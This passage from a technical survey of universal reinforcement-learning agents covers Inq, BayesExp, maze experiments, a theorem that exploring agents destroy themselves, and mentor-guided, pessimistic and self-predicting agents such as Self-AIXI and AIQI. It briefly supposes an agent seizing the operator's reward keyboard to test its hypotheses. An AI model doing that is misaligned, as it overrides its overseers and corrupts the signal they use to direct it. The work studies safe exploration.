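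A rough count explains the ratio. Each exploration phase that begins before step $t$ has an expected information gain of more than $\varepsilon_t$. With a prior entropy of 10 bits, the expected number of such phases is therefore at most $10/\varepsilon_t$, and each lasts at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$, this is at most about 316 phases of 33 steps in the first million steps, or 1% of the time.

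That is what the agent expects under its own mixture. In a particular environment with prior weight 1/1,000, the bound is 1,000 times larger, which is too large to limit anything at step one million. But by step 10 billion, it limits exploration to less than 2% of the time. When the agent isn't exploring, no plan within the horizon offers more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits of information. Its predictions about every such plan are then nearly correct, so the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true environment.

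A better proof could not remove the condition on the horizon for BayesExp. If BayesExp breaks ties by a fixed rule, it is a deterministic policy, so the impossibility theorem for long horizons applies to it. That theorem rules out the discount weights $1/t^2$ but not weights such as $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) examines how quickly such agents learn when the environment belongs to a finite set, whose members need not be Markov decision processes. It shows that carefully combining the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one gives a minimax bound on sample complexity, which is the number of steps at which the agent falls short of optimal performance by more than a given amount. A minimax bound is the best that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst case. The algorithm also adapts when the environment is easier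 than the worst case.

### Inq

BayesExp can't be strongly optimal, because the impossibility theorem rules out strong optimality for every deterministic policy. Whenever BayesExp begins an exploration phase, it must explore for a whole effective horizon, so its value may drop sharply. These drops become rare but don't necessarily become small.

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, explores without committing itself. They call a plan that maximises expected information gain over $m$ steps an $m$-step expedition. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those that began up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of each one with probability

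$$\rho = \min\Big\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}} \Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information that the expedition was expected to yield when it began and $\eta$ is a constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. The more there is to learn, the more likely it is to explore.

The first term in the formula caps the probabilities so that they add up to at most 1. An expedition of length $m$ has $m$ possible starting times, which together get a probability of at most $1/(m(m+1))$, and these bounds sum to 1 over all lengths.

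To complete an expedition, Inq has to choose it again at every step, and for long expeditions this is very unlikely.

| Length of expedition | Highest probability at each step | Highest chance of choosing it at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/46,656 |
| 5 | 1/150 | about 1 in 76 billion |

Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but they argue that the value of an agent that always completed long expeditions would plummet infinitely often. Thompson sampling has this problem on unrewarded expeditions, which it can't abandon halfway. Inq can abandon an expedition at any step, and it becomes almost certain to do so as its probability of exploring falls.

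### Why Inq is strongly optimal

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq's gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable stochastic environment, provided its horizon is bounded. No earlier agent had this guarantee. The prior must have finite entropy, so they use $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$, with a small positive $\varepsilon$, instead of the usual $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

1. **Inq explores less and less.** If an expedition of length $m$ has probability $\rho$ at each step, Inq completes it with probability at least $\rho^m$, and completing it yields at least $\rho/\eta$ in expected information. Starting it therefore contributes at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ to the expected total. Since the prior contains only a finite amount of information, these contributions must have a finite sum, so $\rho$ goes to zero. The caps limit the total probability of very long expeditions, so the overall probability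 of exploring goes to zero too.
2. **No plan has much left to teach.** The caps don't change over time, so $\rho$ can only go to zero if the expected information gain does. Even the most informative plan of any given length therefore becomes uninformative, and so do all the others.
3. **The mixture becomes accurate for every plan.** The weight of the true environment $\mu$ stays above zero with probability 1. By the same inequality as for the knowledge-seeking agent, the mixture's predictions then approach those of $\mu$, whichever plan the agent might follow.
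4. **Inq earns nearly the optimal reward.** Choose a length $m$ that covers all but $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight. Once the mixture is accurate over $m$ steps, the Bayes-optimal policy is nearly optimal in $\mu$, and Inq follows it for the next $m$ steps with a probability that approaches 1.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the last step needs $m = 44$. If the probability of exploring has fallen to 0.0001, exploration adds about 0.004 to the gap. The proof bounds the other errors by $4\varepsilon = 0.04$, so the total is below 0.045.

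Inq avoids the impossibility theorem because it never permanently stops testing for a locked reward. If the lock exists, the environment that contains it keeps a positive weight, and until Inq learns about the lock, the expedition that would open it keeps offering at least some fixed amount of information. The expedition's probability therefore stays above a fixed level, and Inq eventually completes it with probability 1. If there is no lock, failed tests gradually leave less to learn, so Inq tests less often and loses less reward to exploration, without ever stopping entirely.

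The condition on the horizon excludes agents that look further ahead over time. Inq's predictions over any fixed horizon eventually become accurate, but a growing horizon may grow faster than Inq learns. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would then fail, and suspect more tentatively that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. BayesExp and Thompson sampling both allow some growing horizons, but they have different guarantees.

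Inq is incomputable, though it would be computable for a finite class. In Markov decision processes, simpler methods such as occasional random actions are enough for asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues designed Inq for environments that keep producing new situations. A chatbot, for example, never sees the same conversation state twice, because the person it talks to remembers what came before.

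### Tests in small mazes

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reported experiments with several of these agents in 2017. The main setting was a 10 × 10 maze of the kind used in Aslanides's tests, with one dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. Hitting a wall brought a penalty of 10. The agent could see only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, and the dispenser looked like any other empty tile.

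Even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile allows about 70 billion mazes, too many for a mixture over all of them, so the agents used one of two smaller models. In the first, the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, which meant at most 100 hypotheses. In the second, called the Dirichlet model, the agent held separate beliefs about each tile, so it was also uncertain about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they gave reward.

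The planner was a Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action by simulating possible futures. It used 600 simulations per action and looked six steps ahead. All agents used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

- **Bayes-optimal agent.** This agent explored more of the maze and earned significantly more reward with the Dirichlet model, because it had more to learn. With either model, it had largely stopped exploring by about step 150. In a larger maze of 20 × 20 tiles, it settled at a poor dispenser without having found a better one.
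- **Knowledge-seeking agents.** With the first model, the entropy-seeking agents found the dispenser and stayed there, since its random payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn at that point and wandered at random, so it covered slightly more ground. With the Dirichlet model it had a considerable lead. In one run it had found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and visited over 90% of the maze by step 440.
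- **Thompson sampling.** This agent earned less than the Bayes-optimal agent, as in the earlier maze tests by Aslanides. The difference shrank when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and looked ten steps ahead, because Thompson sampling plans more cheaply.
- **Minimum description length agent.** With a dispenser that always paid, the agent that follows the simplest consistent hypothesis did significantly better than the Bayes-optimal agent. The hypotheses were so alike that the experimenters ranked them by location, starting near the agent. This agent therefore checked nearby tiles first, while the other often went deep into the maze too soon.

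These results depend heavily on the planner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next six steps hold less than 6% of the discount weight. The Bayes-optimal agent did worse when the dispenser always gave reward than when it gave reward 75% of the time, although the first task is easier to learn. The experimenters attribute this to the agent ruling out hypotheses so quickly that its short-horizon planner could no longer find any reward to aim for.

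In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. They kept the discount factor, the 600 simulations, the six-step planning and the 50 runs, and set $\eta = 1$. The maze again had one dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The three agents performed about equally well in mazes of 10 × 10 tiles. In 20 × 20 mazes, Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling.

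Cohen and colleagues think this is because a Thompson sampling agent in a large maze often draws a dispenser location more than six steps away. It can't plan that far ahead, so it moves at random, whereas the other two always have a reason to visit new tiles. They add that good exploration in a maze only requires visiting new places. That makes a maze a weak test of Inq, whose theoretical advantage is in environments that change after a long time or reward only long sequences of actions. Planning only six steps ahead also limited Inq's expeditions to six steps. The comparison didn't include the plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it doesn't show whether the extra exploration earned more reward than ordinary Bayesian planning.

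## Irreversible mistakes and the cost of exploring everything

Nothing in those mazes could permanently harm an agent, so exploring too much only wasted time. In environments where mistakes can be permanent, the exploration that makes an agent asymptotically optimal can also do it permanent harm.

### One unopened door

The door that the optimistic agent walked through shows why. Staying in the room gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The door leads permanently either to a treasure, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or to a trap, which gives 0.

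The two environments look identical until the agent opens the door. If the agent has some chance of never opening it, then in the treasure environment it has the same chance of ending up permanently 0.5 below the optimum, which violates all four kinds of asymptotic optimality. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments, in any of these senses, must therefore open the door with probability 1, even when the door hides the trap. The agent's prior may affect when it opens the door but not whether it does, even if the prior gives the trap a probability of 99.9%.

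A Bayes-optimal agent opens the door only if the treasure has a probability above 1/2. In the safe-arm example, a more patient agent had a lower threshold, because a failed test lost only one step's reward. Here a failed test loses 0.5 at every step forever, and a successful one gains the same amount, so the threshold is 1/2 for every discount factor.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result, which they call "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated) the Strong Cat". It covers any event that an agent might cause, including its own destruction.

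An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognisable chances to cause it. More exactly, some type of situation must recur forever, and a program must be able to recognise it. For some fixed $k$ and $\varepsilon$, there must also be a computable policy that causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$ when the agent follows it for $k$ steps from such a situation. If no such situation and policy exist, the event becomes inaccessible.

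Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave open what counts as destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, or that a particular person reading the history would judge the agent destroyed. An agent is incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible. The term "incapacitated" suits a person or an autopilot, which would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself, but not a chess program, which never had that ability.

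The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1:

$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The conclusion for a weakly optimal agent is slightly weaker: either it is destroyed, or its chances to destroy itself no longer make up a positive fraction of all steps.

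The proof shows that the agent has to try everything over and over. For example, suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step in a town with a rickety bridge. The bridge leads to nothing of value, and each time the agent steps onto it, there is a 1% chance that the bridge collapses and destroys the agent.

1. Suppose there is some chance that the agent steps onto the bridge exactly $n$ times and then never again, although it survives and the bridge stays within reach.
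2. Let $\nu$ be the same as the true environment until the agent steps onto the bridge for the $(n+1)$th time, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable, because a program only has to count.
3. An agent that has stopped using the bridge gets the same percepts in both environments. Its value in $\nu$ is 0.5, but one more step onto the bridge would give it a reward of 1 forever.
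4. The agent is therefore not strongly optimal in $\nu$, which contradicts the guarantee. So as long as it survives, it keeps stepping onto the bridge.
5. Its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000, and it goes to zero.

If the dangerous act takes many steps, a reward at the end may be too distant to matter when the agent begins. The proof therefore adds one step at a time. If the agent takes the first step infinitely often, then it is infinitely often one step away from completing a two-step routine, and an immediate reward for that second step is too large to ignore. The same argument then applies to the third step and so on.

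Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything in this sense, even where the No Heaven Assumption fails. Thompson sampling requires this separate claim because nobody has proved that it is weakly optimal.

### How far the theorem reaches

The No Heaven Assumption fails in the two-lever example, where the right lever always gives a reward of 1. An agent that pulls this lever has the highest possible value, so it can stop exploring without breaking any guarantee. But if the lever gave a reward of 1 only 80% of the time, the assumption would hold, and the agent would have to keep testing everything else. Most realistic tasks are more like this second case.

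An agent with a weaker goal can explore less. If it only has to come within 0.1 of the optimum, it can stop exploring once its value stays above 0.9, because the value can't exceed 1 in any environment.

The word "incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. An agent might become so robust that its chance of destroying itself in any fixed number of steps shrinks towards zero. Its destruction would then become inaccessible, although it might have lost no useful ability. Cohen and colleagues concede that destruction, if defined narrowly, could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons".

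The theorem sets no deadline either. BayesExp can wait millions of steps before it tries an unpromising arm, so an agent may finish its work before it runs a fatal test. But its designer can't rely on this delay, because the guarantee is useful only if it takes effect during the agent's working life, and the agent would then face the danger in that time too.

Researchers already knew that agents with low regret in trap-free environments fall into traps when traps exist. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret and still dooms the agent.

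### Whether Bayes-optimality is the better standard

One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would eventually have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and they call this reasonable in light of their theorem. They illustrate it with an agent that has $\gamma = 0.9$ and two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to that step never coming and 1/4 to its having come already. At the start, testing the second action has an expected value of about 0.59, compared with 1/2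 for staying with the first, so the agent should explore. But if it tests the second action at step 100 and gets 0, it is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so it never tests again.

The main objection to judging agents by Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality, as some readers conclude we should, is that how much a Bayes-optimal agent learns depends entirely on its prior. As the dogmatic prior showed, almost any computable policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal doesn't tell us whether it will leave a fatal door shut or open an obviously safe one. Asymptotic optimality at least constrains how the agent performs in the true environment, though meeting that requirement may be fatal.

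Another response is that the theorem's class of environments is too large, because it contains every computable world, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People are confident that this won't happen, so they can act well without testing everything. Excluding such worlds removes the most far-fetched reasons to explore, but the door example needs only two ordinary environments. Shrinking the class helps only if it removes either the environment with the treasure or the one with the trap, and somebody must know which one to remove.

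One candidate for a standard in between is good average performance over a set of plausible environments, though an agent that maximises such an average is again Bayes-optimal, with the weights as its prior. Cohen and colleagues know of no formal guarantee for general environments that is stronger than matching a fixed benchmark but doesn't doom the agent, and they leave finding one as an open problem.

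### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

The usual solution is to assume that the environment is recoverable, so that early mistakes by Thompson sampling and other exploring agents do no lasting harm. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a related approach in which learning proceeds in episodes. Some versions assume that the environment resets after each episode. Others compare the agent only with a policy that starts the current episode from the agent's current state, so a trap from an earlier episode doesn't count against the agent.

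These assumptions suit a program that practises in a good simulator. Kosoy's counterexamples are spacecraft and surgery, where a simulation may miss details that matter and a single error can be fatal. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that every mistake is reversible with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms that assume a bell curve often do only slightly worse when real noise departs from it, but an algorithm that assumes every mistake is reversible can fail completely when one isn't.

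A more modest approach is for the agent to explore only where it is already confident that the consequences can't be permanent, as people do when they try a new dish at a restaurant. The agent then needs a reliable model of which actions are reversible, and it can't safely learn that model by trial and error.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Human children don't get that knowledge by trial and error alone. Cohen and colleagues point out that, until a child can judge which risks to avoid, parents keep the child's surroundings nearly safe to explore, so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. Their agent Mentee has a mentor for a similar purpose.

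Like Inq, Mentee explores with a probability based on expected information gain, in this case about both the environment and the mentor's policy. When it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action, whereas Inq follows the most informative plan. Otherwise, Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action.

If the horizon is bounded and the agent's priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and

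$$\liminf_{t \to \infty} \big( V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t}) \big) \geq 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

So Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and may do better. The mentor has to be safe, but it doesn't have to be an expert. It also doesn't have to recognise danger, which is an advantage over relying on a supervisor to stop bad actions, because a person might never carry out a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions, yet fail to see where it was leading if a machine began it.

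This guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it measures both values from Mentee's own history. If Mentee assigns probability 0.9 to a treasure being behind the door, the Bayes-optimal action is to open it. If Mentee then finds the trap, the mentor could do no better from there, and the inequality still holds. Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward.

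Mentee's test environment was a 10 × 10 maze where falling into a trap gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Only Mentee had access to the mentor, so its advantage is unsurprising. The test also left out the plain Bayes-optimal agent, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would have come from caution alone.

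Kosoy proves more about a much smaller class, a finite set of Markov decision processes with finitely many states. The agent samples a hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling, but takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take the best action with at least some small probability. In an ordinary bandit, which has no traps, even an advisor who chooses at random meets these conditions.

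Kosoy measures regret from the first step against the best policy, so falling into a trap counts in full. The agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. If this horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the bound on the number of delegations to the advisor grows only tenfold. The average loss and the share of decisions that need the advisor therefore both shrink.

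Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how far such results can be extended. They treat the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs to get the chance of avoiding it in every round. A payoff of 0.999 per round gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either keeps asking the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard setting, where there are no catastrophes, regret and the rate of queries can both go to zero.

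Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the positive result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible moves in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Regret and the number of queries both grow more slowly than time. They suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can become self-sufficient and earn high reward in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment without resets. The agent must be able to apply what it learns in one state to similar states. AIXI's class of environments has no such similarity, because two histories that differ in a single percept can lead to completely different futures.

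### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the danger that remains when Mentee acts for itself. Their agent has a pessimism level $\beta$, such as 0.95. At each step it collects the most probable environments until they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior weight. It then chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these environments:

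$$\pi^\beta \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent opens the door only if the treasure has a probability above 0.95. If that probability is 0.9, the agent has to include the trap among the environments it considers, and the worst case of opening the door is then 0. A less pessimistic agent, with $\beta = 0.8$, would leave the trap out at the same probability and open the door.

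Such an agent would learn little on its own, so it too has a mentor. It samples an environment and a model of the mentor from its posteriors, and defers to the mentor if the mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers if every policy has a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

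They also prove a safety result that Mentee lacks. Take any event that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

Nobody has to describe the event to the agent. The proof uses an environment $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like the true environment $\mu$ until the event happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Because their predictions match until then, the weight of $\mu_E$ stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ is always among the environments the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers. The same kind of environment that serves as a safeguard here was a flaw in the dogmatic prior, where it stopped AIXI from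 exploring.

This requires extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 1/1,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first to raise the weight of $\mu$. If the weight rises to 1/2, $\beta = 0.999995$ is enough. But letting the mentor act alone can't raise $c_E$, because the mentor's safe actions never distinguish $\mu$ from $\mu_E$.

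The agent also avoids good events that have no precedent. The caution that keeps it from being the first to cause an explosion may also keep it from being the first to find a cure. Cohen and Hutter still expect it to outperform a human mentor, because people often miss patterns that the evidence makes 99% certain. Their argument for this is informal. The agent is also intractable except with very simple classes of environments.

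One of the paper's examples shows a gap in the protection. The mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2, so the agent learns to choose heads more often, whatever its $\beta$. An observer of these choices might become 99% sure that they are biased. The mentor alone would probably never cause this, but with the agent involved it happens with probability 1. This is consistent with the safety theorem only because the theorem excludes steps where the mentor acts. With $\beta$ close to 1, the agent probably brings the observer close to 99%, and the mentor makes the flip that crosses the threshold. The mentor therefore has to be safe even in situations that it would never have reached alone.

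Pessimism also discourages some experiments that a Bayes-optimal agent might find worthwhile. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards at a keyboard. All the evidence fits two hypotheses, that the reward is whatever someone types or that it is the operator's satisfaction. A Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses expects little from this, because under the worse one it would only annoy the operator. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation and don't claim to have settled the matter.

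In a newer approach, the agent is pessimistic about only some questions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests it on a bandit that may contain a trap.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to each arm's rewards, but none to whether the world is safe or risky, and plans for the worse of the two. A badly wrong prior on that question can therefore mislead the Bayesian agents in the comparison, but not this one. In the door example, an agent that planned this way would stay in the room even if the treasure were 99% likely.

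## Universal agents that predict their own values instead of planning

Every universal agent described so far learns about its environment and then searches for a good plan, repeating the search after each new percept. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this effort by training a neural network to predict the moves that their search would pick. Two other universal agents drop the search. At each step, they predict how much reward would follow each action, given how they expect to behave afterwards, and take the action with the highest predicted reward.

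### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined Self-AIXI, an agent with two Bayesian mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments. The other, $\zeta$, is a mixture over policies and serves as the agent's model of itself. The agent updates $\zeta$ from its own actions, just as it updates $\xi$ from percepts. Its estimate of an action's value is

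$$Q^\zeta_\xi(h_{<t}, a) = \sum_{\pi \in \mathcal{P}} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, Q^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}, a).$$

Here $\omega$ is the posterior weight of a policy, and $Q^\pi_\nu$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards in environment $\nu$. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXI instead assumes that it will act optimally from the next step on, and has to compute those optimal actions.

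Self-AIXI improves one action at a time. Suppose a reward takes two steps to reach. When the agent is one step away, it can tell that the last step leads to the reward, so it takes that step. Its self-model then learns to predict the last step, which raises the predicted value of the first.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value in the mixture approaches AIXI's, in expectation over Self-AIXI's histories. They chose this target because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. So even if the theorem holds, Self-AIXI may stop exploring too early, as AIXI does.

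The proof needs two assumptions. First, the class of policies in the self-model must contain Self-AIXI's own policy, and the paper gives no example of such a class. Second, the agent must be "sensible off-policy", which limits how much worse its predicted behaviour can be after an action it avoids than after the action it takes.

### An agent that does not trust itself

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the second assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". Wyeth credits the counterexample to a researcher writing as Diffractor. In it, an agent that swims very well wants to move to a better island.

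Suppose the agent's own island gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the better one gives 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Jumping into the water and swimming across takes two unrewarded steps, so the best plan is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Once in the water, the agent could also sink and get 0 forever. It knows all of this, but its self-model gives only a 50% chance that it would swim. It therefore values jumping at 0.405 and stays where it is. It would swim if it were in the water, but it never jumps, so the self-model gets no evidence of this and the 50% never changes.

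AIXI would plan both steps and cross. Self-AIXI fails because it never tests a hypothesis about itself, just as an agent may never try the better of two levers.

The second assumption rules this example out. The proof uses the gap between the optimal value and the value the agent expects from its own predicted behaviour, which is $0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31$ on the island and $0.9 - 0.45 = 0.45$ in the water. The assumption requires the gap after the worst available action to be less than $1/\gamma$ times the gap after the action the agent takes, on average. Here the ratio is 1.45, which exceeds the limit of 1.11. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic classes of environments, but this environment is simple and the agent knows it completely.

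Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem for an agent that is nearly certain it will follow its own policy but later added a note that the theorem is broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

Self-distrust can also be useful. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions and never predicts them, so it would keep entering those rooms, intending to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it malfunctions there and stay out.

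### How AIQI chooses an action

Random exploration solves the swimmer's problem, because an agent that sometimes jumps in at random discovers that it can swim. Kim and Lee add random exploration to Self-AIXI and use it in their own agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI).

AIQI doesn't model the environment at all. It predicts only its return, which is its discounted reward over the next $H$ steps:

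$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

AIQI rounds each return down to one of $M$ evenly spaced levels. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $H = 66$ and $M = 1{,}000$, a reward of 1/2 at every step gives a return of about 0.4995, which AIQI records as 0.499. AIQI's hypotheses are return-predictors, which assign a probability to each level given a history and an action. It mixes them by Bayes' rule, as AIXI mixes environments.

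AIQI uses this mixture to compute the expected return of each action. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. Kim and Lee present AIQI as the first model-free agent (one without an explicit model of the environment) proven to be asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in general environments. Earlier work had repeatedly listed finding such an agent as an open problem.

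### Returns that arrive late

An agent sees each percept immediately, but it can compute a return only after $H$ steps. At step 1,000, an agent with $H = 66$ can't yet compute its return from step 999, which depends on rewards up to step 1,064. The history it learns from therefore can't include a return for every step.

AIQI inserts returns into the history only once every $N$ steps, counting back from the present. With $N = 104$, the history it uses at step 1,000 contains the returns from steps 896, 792, 688 and so on. The latest of these depends on rewards up to step 961, which the agent has already received. At step 1,001 it uses the returns from steps 897, 793 and so on, and a separate mixture makes the prediction. AIQI needs 104 mixtures, one for each position in the cycle, so after a million steps each has been trained on fewer than 10,000 returns.

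A period of 66 would be enough to make the inserted returns available. The other 38 steps are needed for the proof, which uses what AIQI would predict in futures that haven't happened. Suppose the agent is at step 1,000 and a possible history runs on to step 1,038. The latest return inserted in that history comes from step 934 and depends on rewards up to step 999. The agent already has those rewards, so every inserted return is known, although the last 38 steps are imaginary. If $N$ equalled $H$, the proof could not use imagined futures in this way.

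### From good predictions to a small gap

Let $\pi$ be AIQI's policy and let $\nu$ be the true environment. The proof has four steps.

1. **The predictions become accurate on the actual history.** If each mixture gives positive weight to the true return-predictor, its predictions merge with the truth by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.
2. **They also become accurate on nearby possible histories.** AIQI takes each of its $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, so it has some chance of following any plan for the next few steps. If a plan has probability $p$, the average error along it is at most about $1/p$ times the overall error.
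3. **The one-step gap becomes small.** This gap, $\delta_1(h) = \max_a Q^\pi_\nu(h,a) - V^\pi_\nu(h)$, is what the agent could gain by choosing its next action perfectly and then behaving as usual. AIQI takes the action with the best prediction except when it explores, so the gap is at most twice the prediction error plus $2\tau$.
4. **The whole gap becomes small.** Let $\Delta(h)$ be the agent's gap after history $h$, and let $a'$ be the action whose optimal value most exceeds its value under $\pi$. Then

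$$\Delta(h) \leq \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\Delta(ha'e)\big] + \delta_1(h).$$

Applying this inequality $L$ times gives

$$\Delta(h) \leq \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \gamma^l\, \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\delta_1 \text{ after } l \text{ steps of } a'\big].$$

The swimmer example shows why the second step is necessary. Suppose an agent would sink if it jumped. On the island, its one-step gap is zero, because jumping and then sinking is worse than staying. In the water, its one-step gap is 0.9, because it could swim instead. The agent falls 0.31 short of the optimum on the island even though its one-step gap there is zero. The proof therefore needs small one-step gaps along the path that the agent is failing to take. The "sensible off-policy" condition assumed this, but with random exploration it can be proved.

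The same argument works for Self-AIXI with random exploration. The argument needs no buffer of extra steps here, because Self-AIXI predicts actions and percepts, which it observes without delay. It still requires the true environment to be in the environment class and the agent's own policy to be in the policy class.

### The parameters for a gap of 0.1

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires:

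- an exploration rate $\tau$ of at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10 = 0.001$
- at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)) = 1{,}000$ return levels
- a return horizon $H$ of 66 steps, beyond which at most 0.001 of the discount weight remains
- a period $N$ of at least $66 + \log_{0.9} 0.02$, which rounds up to 104.

The look-ahead in the proof is then $L = N - H + 1 = 39$ steps. Each source of error gets a fifth of the permitted gap:

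| Source of error | What controls it | Largest contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap left after 39 steps | Period | 0.02 |
| Rounding of returns | Number of levels | 0.02 |
| Rewards beyond the return horizon | Return horizon | 0.02 |
| Random actions | Exploration rate | 0.02 |
| Remaining prediction error | Experience | 0.02 |

A more patient agent needs stricter settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the exploration rate has to be at most 0.0001, and the theorem requires 10,000 levels, a return horizon of 917 steps and a period of at least 1,307.

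Only the prediction error depends on time, and the proof requires it to be very small. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, a particular action may have a probability of only 0.0005, and a plan may need 39 such actions in a row. The proof therefore requires the distance between the predicted and true distributions to fall below about $5 \times 10^{-130}$. The merging theorem guarantees that this happens eventually, but gives no bound on how long it takes. AIQI may act well long before then.

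### Why the exploration rate can stay constant

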